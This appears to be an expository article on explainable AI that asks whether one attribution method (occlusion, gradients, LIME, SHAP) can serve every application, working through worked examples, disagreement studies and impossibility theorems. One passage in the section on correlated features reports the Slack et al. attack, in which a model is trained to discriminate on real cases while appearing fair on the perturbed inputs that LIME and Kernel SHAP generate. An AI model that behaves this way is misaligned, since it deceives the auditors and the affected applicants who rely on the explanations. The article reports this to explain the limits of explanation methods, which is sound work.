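# Whether one explanation method can serve every application of deep learning

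## What it would mean for an explanation method to work in every application

An explanation method is a procedure that takes a trained machine-learning model, and usually one input, and returns an account of why the model gave its output. Researchers wrote similar procedures for the expert systems of the 1980s. They returned to the problem when deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, produced models whose reasoning nobody could inspect directly. Neural networks now classify medical scans, score loan applications and predict the effects of DNA sequences. People in these fields want explanations for different reasons, and researchers disagree about whether one method can serve them all. Duque Anton, Schneider and Schotten (2022), in *On Explainability in AI-Solutions*, surveyed work from medicine, commerce, criminal justice and other fields, and judged a single solution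 unlikely. Other researchers continue to build methods meant for any model.

A trained network is a function *f*. Its input *x* is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or the entries in one row of a table. Its output *f*(*x*) is a number or a short list of numbers, such as one score per animal category. Between input and output, the network computes layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. An engineer with access to the network can print every activation, but there may be millions, and none is labeled. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes black boxes like this, which are too complicated for any person to understand, from those that are opaque only because a company keeps them secret.

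An explanation can help people find and fix a fault in a network. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes several image networks, trained on photographs of faces, that consistently labelled people in neckties as not smiling. Neckties correlated with gender in those photographs, so the networks could discriminate by gender without anyone intending it. Stefanowski's group used an explanation method to find the faulty cue, then tried several techniques for removing it without retraining the networks. Most of the techniques worked, and measures of fairness between groups improved.

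### The main kinds of explanation

Most methods are post hoc, meaning that an analyst applies them after training without changing the model. Feature attribution scores each part of the input by its influence on the output, and for an image, these scores form a heat map. A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates the complex one, often only for inputs close to a particular one. A counterfactual explanation states which change to the input would have changed the output. In Rudin's example, an applicant who was refused a loan would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. Explanation by example presents known cases that resemble the one being explained.

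The alternative to all of these is a model that people can read directly. Rudin prints one in full, a list of rules that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. For everyone else, it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary risk score with more than 130 factors that American courts use in bail and parole decisions.

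Some methods are model-agnostic, meaning they need only a model's inputs and outputs. LIME and SHAP are the best known of these. Other methods need access to the network's internals.

### Gradient and occlusion

The two simplest attributions fit on a line each. The gradient of feature *i* is the rate at which the output moves when that feature moves slightly:

gradientᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, taken at the input x

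Occlusion is the drop in the output when the feature goes missing. Since a network cannot run on an input with a hole in it, the analyst puts a baseline value *b* in the feature's place, such as black for a pixel:

occlusionᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by bᵢ)

One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every feature. Occlusion requires running the network again for each feature or image patch, but it needs access only to the network's outputs.

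Gradients and occlusion can disagree completely. Suppose the output is min(x, 1), which rises with x up to 1 and then stays flat, and let x = 2 with a baseline of 0. The gradient is 0 because a slight change in x doesn't affect the output. Occlusion gives 1 − 0 = 1 because replacing x with the baseline lowers the output from 1 to 0. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Occlusion can also miss features that matter. If the output is max(x₁, x₂) and both features equal 1, removing either one changes nothing, so each scores 0, even though removing both lowers the output to 0.

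The baseline matters as much as the formula. If occlusion covers a black cat's fur with a black patch, the pixels don't change, so the method assigns the fur no influence even if the network relies on it. Someone has to decide what "absent" means for the data, because the formula doesn't specify it.

### Where the application enters

Whether an explanation method works depends partly on the type of data. An analyst can highlight the regions of a photograph that drive the output, and a viewer will recognise an ear or a wheel. Duque Anton and colleagues point out that the same highlighting, applied to a table with a great many columns, gives people no understanding of the reasoning, because the values mean little to them on their own. The analyst then needs something more, such as a base of domain knowledge to map the result onto.

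Many explanation methods depend on a network's architecture, or design, because they use its internal computations. Relevance propagation, the family of methods behind the necktie finding, passes scores backward from the output one layer at a time, so it needs a rule for each type of layer. A rule written for a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, does not cover the attention layers of a transformer, the design behind current language models. Gradient-based methods can fail completely on models other than neural networks. For example, the output of a decision tree changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

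People can also ask different questions about the same model and data. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a system that sorts pictures of arthropods by their features. If someone asks why a picture counts as a spider rather than a beetle, the system can answer that it has eight legs instead of six, without mentioning eyes or wings. But bees and flies both have six legs in Miller's table of features, so the leg count doesn't explain why a picture counts as a bee rather than a fly. For that question, the system needs to cite the stinger or the four wings.

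Finally, the method would have to suit users with different amounts of time and different expertise. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, contrast someone making a decision at the bedside, who needs an explanation that is quick to grasp, with a scientist who may spend hours on a large biological data set. A clinician may prefer a larger model that confirms known facts to a smaller, more opaque one, while a hospital ethicist may care mainly about whether the decisions are ethical.

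### Three senses of generalising

An explanation method can generalise in three senses. The weakest is applicability, which means that someone can run the method in the new setting. Faithfulness means that the explanation correctly describes what the model does there. Usefulness means that people or programs do the end task, such as finding a faulty cue or deciding a case, better with the explanation than without it.

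An explanation method can be applied to a model without faithfully describing what the model computes. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear surrogate to COMPAS scores, with race among its inputs, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race, so a surrogate can track the scores closely while relying on a feature that the original model does not use. COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, and it may not depend on race beyond those correlations. Matching the scores therefore did not establish how COMPAS computes them. Fidelity, the usual measure of a surrogate, has the same weakness because it measures agreement between outputs. Stefanowski cites experiments by Guidotti in which rule-based explainers failed to recover all the features in the true rules as the number of features grew.

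Rudin argues more broadly that every explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original. A surrogate that agrees with its model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases. This is a serious problem for surrogates that stand in for a whole model, but it has less force against gradients and counterfactuals, which describe much less of the model's behavior. Anyone with access to the loan model can check a counterfactual by subtracting $1,000 of debt and running the model again to see whether the answer changes.

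An explanation can be faithful to a network and still be useless to the reader. Rudin reproduces two heat maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Both may accurately mark the pixels that matter to the network, but they do not help a reader understand why it labeled the photograph a husky rather than a flute. Miller argues more generally that extracting and displaying a chain of causes is causal attribution, and that for most AI models a lay user cannot be expected to turn that into an explanation.

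An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Miller notes that a designer whose goal is trust might do better with a convincing explanation than with the true one. So increased trust alone doesn't make an explanation useful; it has to help the user do the end task better.

### The argument that explanations depend on context

The philosophical case goes back to Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* discusses in detail. Earlier philosophers of science, such as Carl Hempel, looked for a structure that all good explanations share, regardless of who asks for them. Van Fraassen held that an explanation answers a why-question, which has three parts: a fact, a contrast class of alternatives that did not occur, and a relevance relation that determines what kind of information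 counts as an answer. "Why is this conductor warped?" may mean why this conductor is warped when another is straight, or why it is warped today when it was not yesterday. The answer may need to give the cause of the warping or the function of the shape in a power station. On this view, explanation is "a three-term relation between theory, fact, and context", and a relation between theory and fact alone will never fit more than a few examples.

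Occlusion, for example, fixes both the contrast and the relevance relation. It compares the input with a copy in which one feature is blanked, and it measures relevance by the change in one score. A user who asks why the network labeled an image "husky" rather than "wolf" is asking about a different contrast, and the occlusion map for "husky" alone may not contain the answer.

Miller reached a similar position from psychology and cognitive science, after surveying more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, often without saying what the other thing is. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door instead of leaving it shut, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either. People also expect an explanation to select one or two causes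 from a possibly endless number. Finally, explanation is social, and the explainer fits it to what the listener seems to believe already. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) applies these three properties to art history, where scholars construct meaning through dialogue. But Miller's evidence concerns everyday explanation, and an engineer looking for a fault may well want a long list of causes that would overwhelm most people.

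Rudin argues from practice that interpretability depends on the domain and that no all-purpose definition can exist. Sparsity (using few features) is often a good measure of interpretability for tables with meaningful columns, because people can handle only about seven items at once, but it is no use in other domains. Models are usually interpretable because the application constrains their form, for instance by requiring that predicted risk never fall as a certain variable rises.

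How much follows from this depends on the role of context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a modest claim from a strong one. The modest claim, which even Hempel could accept, is that people's interests determine which question they ask. The strong claim is that even after the question is completely specified, whether a given answer explains the fact still depends on interests. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon attacked the strong claim in 1987. They argued that if nothing constrains the relevance relation, one could define a relation of "astral influence" and explain the time of a person's death by the positions of the planets. Van Fraassen can answer that accepted science rules out such relations, but then accepted science, rather than the theory of explanation, mostly determines what counts as an explanation.

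The modest claim, that context only selects the question, is much easier to reconcile with a general explanation method, because the method can take the contrast as an input. To ask why a model answered "husky" rather than "wolf", the analyst applies occlusion to the difference between the two scores, without changing the algorithm. Even writers who favour context-dependence have looked for some order in it. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) favours pragmatic theories because users have to understand the explanations they receive, but it also looks for a version that is reasonably non-subjective. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), which treats explanations as acts of communication that cite causes, tries to describe systematically how relevance varies with context.

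### The case for general methods with local settings

Other disciplines have long used general tools for varied problems. An agronomist and an economist use the same least squares algorithm for regression, but they choose different variables and interpret the coefficients differently. Similarly, the same optimisation solver can handle both scheduling and bridge design once the user specifies an objective and constraints.

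Rudin's own research fits this pattern surprisingly well. Much of it starts from one problem, which is to find the model *f* in a family *F* that minimises

(share of training cases that f misclassifies) + λ × size(f)

The setting λ determines the penalty for complexity. At λ = 0.01, the model gains another term only if that term cuts the error by at least one percentage point. If *F* is the set of lists of if-then rules, solving the problem produces the three-rule arrest model above, which an algorithm called CORELS found in under a minute. If *F* is the set of weighted sums with whole-number weights, solving it produces point scores of the kind that doctors add up by hand. *F*, λ and the meaning of "size" depend on the domain, but the form of the problem stays the same.

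Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested finding out which settings matter by building a table with real tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns, where each cell records how well people did that task with that method. If a few hidden factors account for most of the table, one could use a new task's factors to predict a good method for it. They guessed that the factors include whether the user needs a general pattern or the reason for one decision, how much time there is, and how expert the user is. Preventing a medical error at the bedside and spotting abusive posts on social media may then be similar tasks, since both call for a fairly quick decision about a single case. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) builds on the idea by eliciting these needs in a separate step that guides the design of the algorithm. Doshi-Velez and Kim concede that filling in the table would take a lot of resources,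 because every cell requires an experiment in a real application.

The comparison with statistics is weakest on measurement. A regression has an agreed measure of error, and anyone can compute how much a given λ reduces accuracy, but explanations often have no agreed quantity to minimise. Counterfactuals, for example, should change as little as possible and also describe a realistic case, and these aims can conflict. Stefanowski finds no single best method among the many available. His group's response was itself a general procedure: run several methods, discard every counterfactual that another one beats on all criteria, and choose from the rest the one closest to an ideal point. This formula settles the trade-off, but whether it picks the explanation a particular loan applicant needs depends on the applicant.

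### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the possible tests into three levels, and the level of a test limits which sense of generalising it can support.

| Level | Who takes part | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | No people | A formal stand-in for quality, such as sparsity or fidelity |
| Human-grounded | Usually lay people, on a simplified task | For example, whether they can predict the model's output from the explanation |
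| Application-grounded | Real users, on the real task or part of it | Performance on the end task, such as errors found |

Tests that use a formal measure are inexpensive, and they suit a method whose proxy for explanation quality has already been validated with people. A good formal test can provide evidence of faithfulness. Only tests with real users on the real task directly measure usefulness. For these, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend a demanding comparison with how much an explanation written by another person would have helped.

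Formal measures nevertheless dominate the literature. Stefanowski reports one review in which 97% of the papers contained the claim that explanations serve users, though most involved no user study. He also describes a human-grounded test that suggests what the less demanding levels of evaluation can miss. In an online survey, 148 people chose the best explanations for photographs of ten familiar animals. ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of an image with learned prototypes, came first with 1,045 points. ACE, which searches for concepts in the data, had 763, and RISE, which masks random parts of the image, had 643. But ACE won for the bison and nearly tied for the elephant, and respondents with no experience of explanation methods preferred it overall. The ranking changed with the picture and the viewer even within this small study, which measured only which explanations people liked,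 not whether anyone caught more of the network's mistakes.

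## LIME and SHAP: methods built to run on any model

LIME and SHAP are model-agnostic, so an analyst can run them on a neural network, a collection of decision trees or a formula in a spreadsheet. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) puts monthly downloads of the Python packages at more than 350,000 for LIME and 6 million for SHAP. There is little doubt that the methods can be applied widely, but it is less clear how much the analyst still has to decide for each application and whether the explanations can be trusted.

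### How LIME works

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a surrogate model around a single input in five steps.

1. Split the input into parts that a person can recognise. In a text these are words. In a photograph they are superpixels, which are patches of adjoining pixels that look alike. The model itself may use quite different features.
2. Switch parts off at random to make altered copies of the input, such as a text with some words deleted or a photograph with some patches greyed out.
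3. Run the model on every copy and record its score for the class in question.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the two and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
5. Fit a weighted sum of the parts to the recorded scores, allowing at most K parts to have a weight other than zero.

The last step minimises

Σ weight(copy) × (model's score − surrogate's score)²

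over all the copies. A technique called Lasso, which drives small coefficients to zero, first selects the K parts, and ordinary least squares then sets their coefficients. These coefficients are the explanation. With 5,000 copies, a laptop took under three seconds to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees. An explanation for Inception, a large image network from Google, took about ten minutes.

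Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of posts it had not seen in training, but LIME traced one of its predictions to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The accuracy test could not expose the problem because the test posts had the same pattern. In further experiments, people without expertise in machine learning used LIME to pick the classifier that would do better in the real world, and to improve a poor classifier by removing misleading words. This is evidence that LIME is useful for one task, finding a faulty cue, in a case where both the cue and the explanation consisted of words.

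Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro". No set of superpixels can explain that label, because the tone covers the whole picture. A weighted sum also fails if the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input. The analyst can detect this failure by checking how well the surrogate matches the model on the altered copies.

### How SHAP works

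Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observed that LIME and five other methods all produce an explanation of the same form:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φ_d z_d

Here zᵢ is 1 if feature *i* is present and 0 if it is absent, φ₀ is the output with every feature absent, and φᵢ is the score of feature *i*. The methods differ only in how they calculate the scores. Lundberg and Lee proved that a single set of scores has all of the following properties:

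- Local accuracy: the scores and φ₀ add up to the model's output.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets a score of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its score does not fall.

The scores are the Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a team among its players. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. The Shapley value of feature *i* is

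φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out *i*, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the amount that *i* adds to the set. The first is the probability that exactly the features in S come before *i* when all *d* features arrive in random order. So the Shapley value is the average amount that the feature adds when it arrives.

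### The same scores for AND and OR

Two models each take two features that can be 0 or 1. The AND model outputs 1 only if both features are 1, and the OR model outputs 1 if at least one is. Both models output 0 at the baseline (0,0) and 1 at the input (1,1).

In the AND model, the first feature to arrive adds 0 and the second adds 1. Each feature arrives first in one of the two possible orders, so each gets (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. In the OR model, the first to arrive adds 1 and the second adds 0, so each again gets (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

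Occlusion gives both features a score of 1 for AND, because removing either one lowers the output from 1 to 0. It gives both a score of 0 for OR, because the output stays at 1. These scores violate local accuracy, since they add up to 2 for AND and 0 for OR, while the output rose by 1 in both models. Starting at the baseline and adding one feature gives the reverse, with each feature scoring 0 for AND and 1 for OR.

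| Question | Calculation | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the output drop if only this feature went away? | Occlusion | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Would this feature be enough by itself? | Adding it to the baseline | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| What is its share of the change from the baseline? | Shapley value | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Suppose an output of 1 means a refused loan, and the features are high debt and a short credit history. An applicant with both who pays off the debt gets the loan under the AND model but is still refused under the OR model. The Shapley values are the same in both cases, so the applicant needs the occlusion scores to see whether paying off the debt would help. A lender that must divide a risk score into contributions that add up to the total needs the Shapley values.

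### Estimating Shapley values

With *d* features there are 2^d combinations, so two features have four and twenty have about a million. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes exact calculation as generally infeasible beyond twenty features. The usual solution is sampling. An analyst puts the features in a random order, starts from the baseline, switches them to their real values one at a time in that order, and records each jump in the output. Over many random orders, a feature's average jump approaches its Shapley value. The variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of orders, so halving the typical error takes four times as many.

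Lundberg and Lee's own estimator, Kernel SHAP, reuses LIME's regression with different weights. A copy that keeps the set S gets the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With four features, a copy that keeps one or three of them has a weight of 0.25, and a copy that keeps two has 0.125. The weight is infinite for the full input and for the empty one, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly at both. LIME's weights fall steadily as more parts go missing. Kernel SHAP therefore has no neighbourhood in LIME's sense, since a copy with almost everything removed counts as much as one with almost nothing removed. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's weights, which its designers chose by judgment, do not yield Shapley values.

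Faster estimators usually give up some generality. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) separates model-agnostic estimators from those that exploit one type of model, such as linear models or deep networks. TreeSHAP, for example, calculates exact values quickly but works only on decision trees.

### Where knowledge of the application enters

As with occlusion, the analyst has to decide what "absent" means, but LIME and SHAP also require several other choices. These choices can change the explanation as much as switching methods would.

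Superpixels and words are only conventions for dividing an input into parts, and the choice of parts affects the explanation. In a heartbeat recording, one-second windows may cut a beat in half, while one-beat windows let the explanation single out an irregular beat. Even rounding a number can change the scores. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) kept a classifier fixed and sorted one feature, age, into bins. The predicted class changed in at most 5.8% of cases, but between 45% and 94% of cases showed a large change in the SHAP score without any change of class. This was not a malfunction of Kernel SHAP. The study proves that binning is equivalent to explaining the original model at a rounded input against rounded background data, so the scores before and after describe different inputs. LIME's scores for age changed by more than their run-to-run variation in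 only two of six conditions, but LIME was also 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between repeated runs.

LIME and SHAP both need something to replace the parts of an input they remove. Ribeiro and colleagues greyed out superpixels, whereas Lundberg and Lee describe LIME as filling them with the average of neighbouring pixels. For tables, the replacement usually comes from background data, and the choice of background can reverse the sign of a score. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP score is its coefficient times the difference between its value and the background average. Suppose that a credit score rises by one point for every $1,000 of income, and an applicant earns $40,000. If the background is all applicants, who earn $50,000 on average, income contributes −10 points. If the background is refused applicants, who earn $30,000 on average, income contributes +10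 points. The background corresponds to van Fraassen's contrast class, and only someone who knows why the applicant is asking can choose it.

**Neighbourhood width.** LIME has a setting, σ, for the width of the neighbourhood, and the AND and OR models show its effect. Suppose an analyst queries all four combinations once, uses ordinary straight-line distance and sets no limit on the number of parts. A copy with one feature missing then has weight q = exp(−1/σ²), and least squares gives each feature a score of 1/(1 + q) in the AND model and q/(1 + q) in the OR model. If the neighbourhood is very narrow, q is close to 0 and the scores approach the occlusion scores of 1 and 0. If it is very wide, q is close to 1 and the scores in both models approach the Shapley value of 0.5. At σ = 1 the scores are 0.73 and 0.27. Changing the width can therefore move LIME's results from occlusion scores to Shapley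 values, even when the model and input stay the same.

SHAP scores depend on whether correlated features are varied independently or together. Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, but in the data the two are always equal, and each is 1 half the time. The average output is 0.5, and the input (1,1) raises it to 1. If the features are varied independently, x₁ accounts for the whole rise, so x₁ scores 0.5 and x₂ scores 0. If the correlation is kept, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so the two features share the rise and each scores 0.25. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the second way, using the expected output given the known features, but proposed assuming independence to make the calculation practical. Kernel SHAP normally makes that assumption.

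The choice matters in the dispute over race in COMPAS scores. If race predicts the features that a score depends on, the correlated version gives race some of the credit even if the model ignores it. Someone who wants to know whether the formula uses race should vary the features independently. However, this creates cases that never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job, and the model's output may be unreliable there because it was not trained on such cases. Sarpong and Commey describe how Slack and colleagues exploited this by training a model to discriminate on real cases but not on the artificial ones that LIME and Kernel SHAP create, so the explanations showed no discrimination. For tables, Sarpong and Commey recommend independent variation as the default, with a discussion of the correlated version where two columns are closely related in meaning.

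### The disagreement problem

With so many settings, two methods can easily give different explanations of one prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of how often this happens and what people do about it. Neely and colleagues had shown in 2021 that several methods rank features differently, but had not asked practitioners what they regard as disagreement.

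Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Almost all said that the raw scores of different methods are not comparable, so they compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers used these answers to define six measures of disagreement between explanations.

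| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top *k* features that both explanations include |
| Rank agreement | Share that also have the same position |
| Sign agreement | Share that also have the same sign |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with both the same position and the same sign |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two rankings over a chosen set of features |
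| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order |

They applied the measures to LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods based on gradients. The first of these four uses the plain gradient, and the second, Gradient × Input, multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and Integrated Gradients averages them along a line from the baseline to the input. The data were two tables (COMPAS records and German credit applications), a collection of news articles, and photographs. The models ranged from logistic regression to deep networks.

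For the neural network trained on COMPAS records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, so features near the top of one ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other. Feature agreement was somewhat higher, but this is weak evidence of consensus because each list contained the top five of only seven features. Any two such lists share at least three features, and two random lists share 71% of their features on average. Disagreement was worse on the German credit data, which have 20 features, and worse still on text, where most pairs of methods placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position.

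For photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both scored superpixels from the same segmentation, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the parts being scored may explain the difference, but the two pairs also use different methods.

In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners each saw five pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and said which they would rely on when the two differed. They chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and Gradient × Input in 7% of those that involved it. A third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and about another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. In 23% of cases, they said that LIME and SHAP are the usual choice for tabular data. Choosing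 by intuition is risky if the purpose is to discover that a model relies on something unexpected. The study could not show whether the participants chose well, because they had no end task, unlike the analysts in experiments on fraud review.

Fourteen participants had encountered disagreement between explanations in their own work. Seven resolved it by personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite method or good documentation, and five had no way to resolve it. Only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful. The paper's figure of 86% for responses that showed arbitrary rules or no answer therefore represents 12 people. The figure fits the interviews, but the sample is small for a claim about the profession.

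### What disagreement says about a model

Sarpong and Commey object that much reported disagreement is between methods that compute different quantities and so should not be expected to agree. They propose checking first that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same parts, then comparing their baselines and treatment of missing features, and then measuring the sampling error. They attribute disagreement under different settings to the settings rather than the model, and count a difference as substantive only if it remains after these checks.

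For a linear model with one fixed baseline, occlusion, Shapley values and an unrestricted LIME fit all give the same scores, whatever the neighbourhood. If their scores differ with that baseline, the model is nonlinear. When occlusion scores add up to more than the change in output, as in the AND model, the features depend on each other. In the OR model they add up to less, because either feature can substitute for the other. An analyst who knows what each method measures can learn from these differences, but the practitioners in Krishna's study mostly treated the methods as competing measures of the same thing. Better reporting of settings would prevent some of that confusion, but an impossibility theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues makes some disagreement unavoidable.

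### Training models so that explainers agree

Schwarzschild and colleagues added a term to the training objective that penalises a network when two explanation methods give poorly correlated scores for its predictions. A setting λ determines how much agreement counts relative to accuracy. Both methods must be differentiable, so the researchers used the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. They tested this training on three tabular datasets, covering bank marketing, California housing and electricity.

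On the housing data, pairwise rank agreement between the two methods rose from 87% to 96% on cases outside the training set. Agreement also rose between methods not used in the training, for example from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME. The networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy on the electricity data, and they remained more accurate than logistic regression on all three tabular datasets.

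The likely mechanism limits what the result means. The simplest way for a network to make the gradient at the input equal the average gradient along the line from the baseline is to keep the gradient the same all along that line. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that this may push the network towards a linear model, for which the methods would largely agree anyway. They don't claim that consensus makes a model more interpretable. The technique may suit a lender that is about to train a new model and wants fewer conflicting explanations, but it cannot help explain a model already in use.

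### When agreement counts as evidence

In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) argue that agreement between explanation methods should increase trust only if the methods have the same goal and each has first passed a test of its own. Scientists often rely more on a result when several methods with different sources of error arrive at it, but explanation methods may all agree and still be wrong. Each method must therefore give similar explanations for similar cases or models, and different explanations for different ones. The methods must also disagree where they should, since methods that produce matching explanations for unrelated predictions are not describing how the model made them.

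By this standard, the correlation of 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP on photographs is modest evidence. Both methods use the same regression on the same kind of altered image, so they share a major source of error, and the attack by Slack and colleagues works against both. Agreement between one of them and a gradient-based method would be stronger evidence. Schuster and Boge also cite a comparison in which no method fully met the requirement that similar cases receive similar explanations, and the model-agnostic methods did worse than the gradient-based ones.

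Schuster and Boge's argument is conceptual, and they report no new experiments. The tolerances that define "similar" and "different" depend on the context, so whoever runs the test has to choose them. They acknowledge that existing studies show only that failing such tests undermines an explanation. Researchers still need to measure how often an explanation that passes is correct, using models where the right answer is known. A strict version of the test can also reject a correct calculation, as it would for the AND and OR models, which differ but have identical Shapley values at (1,1). Schuster and Boge offer a weaker version that allows occasional matches of this kind, but an analyst who applies it still has to know whether the difference between AND and OR matters to the person asking.

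## Mathematical limits on what one attribution method can answer

At the input (1,1), an AND model and an OR model have identical Shapley values, so a loan applicant cannot learn from the scores whether paying off one debt would be enough. More computing time would not help, because the scores are already exact. Since 2022, several groups have proved that failures like this are widespread. Their theorems hold only under certain conditions, so they do not by themselves rule out a general explanation method.

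### Eight methods, one approximation problem

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight common attribution methods all fit a simple model to the network near one input. The explanation is the simple model g that minimises

average of loss(f, g) over altered copies of the input x₀

where f is the network and g is a weighted sum of the features. The neighbourhood is the distribution from which the altered copies come. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and in the loss, which measures how badly g matches f.

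Ribeiro and colleagues originally described LIME in similar terms. The link to gradients is less obvious and depends on a loss that compares slopes instead of outputs. A weighted sum has the same slope everywhere, so the best match to a network whose slope varies is the average slope over the neighbourhood. If the analyst alters the input with random noise, this average is SmoothGrad. As the noise shrinks to zero, the average becomes the plain gradient.

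| Method | How it alters the input | What the simple model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Adds noise that shrinks to zero | Slope |
| SmoothGrad | Adds random noise | Slope |
| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | Adds random noise | Output |
| Integrated Gradients | Scales the whole input by a factor between 0 and 1 | Slope |
| Gradient × Input | Scales the whole input by a factor close to 1 | Slope |
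| LIME | Switches off random features, favouring copies close to the input | Output |
| Kernel SHAP | Switches off random features, with Shapley weights | Output |
| Occlusion | Switches off one feature at a time | Drop in output |

These choices matter even for a linear model. Let f = 2x₁ + 3x₂, with the input (5, 1) and a baseline of zero. The gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME give the weights, 2 and 3. The other five methods multiply each weight by the feature's value and give 10 and 3. The two groups rank the features in opposite orders, and both are correct, because x₂ has more effect per unit while x₁ accounts for more of the output. This may partly explain why Krishna and colleagues found almost no correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on photographs.

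Han and colleagues' framework excludes relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, a related method that passes differences in activation backward, because both can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. It also excludes Grad-CAM, a heat-map method for convolutional networks.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

An explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood can fit badly in another. Han and colleagues made this precise by measuring how far the network is from the whole class G of simple models:

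d(f, G) = the smallest value, over all g in G, of the largest loss anywhere in the input space

The quantity d(f, G) is the worst error of the best simple model. By the theorem, if an explanation g\* is accurate to within some small ε on one neighbourhood of x₀, then its largest error on some other neighbourhood of x₀ is at least d(f, G).

The proof starts from the input where g\* fits f worst, called the adversarial input. The new neighbourhood is the set of points on the straight line from x₀ to that input. Because the line includes the adversarial input, the largest error on it is the largest error of g\* anywhere. That error is at least d(f, G), the lowest worst-case error that any simple model achieves.

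For f(x) = |x| with inputs from −3 to 5, the best-fitting line around x = 1, on the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, is y = x, which has a slope of 1 and no error. On the full range, fitting the outputs by least squares gives a slope of about 0.37. Matching slopes instead of outputs gives 0.25, because the slope of |x| is 1 on five eighths of the range and −1 on the rest.

The line with the smallest worst error on the full range is y = 1.875 + 0.25x, which is off by 1.875 at x = −3, 0 and 5. So d(f, G) is 1.875 when the loss is the absolute error, and the theorem guarantees that y = x is wrong by at least that much somewhere. It is off by 6 at x = −3, where y = x gives −3 and the function equals 3.

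If the network is itself a weighted sum, d(f, G) is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. For other networks, the theorem matters in practice only if someone cares about the neighbourhood where the error is large. An analyst who only wants to know what happens between 0.5 and 1.5 loses nothing by using y = x. The theorem also concerns a fixed explanation, and an analyst with a new neighbourhood can fit a new explanation. Han and colleagues accept this and argue that looking for the best explanation is futile until someone specifies a neighbourhood, and that the framework then determines the answer.

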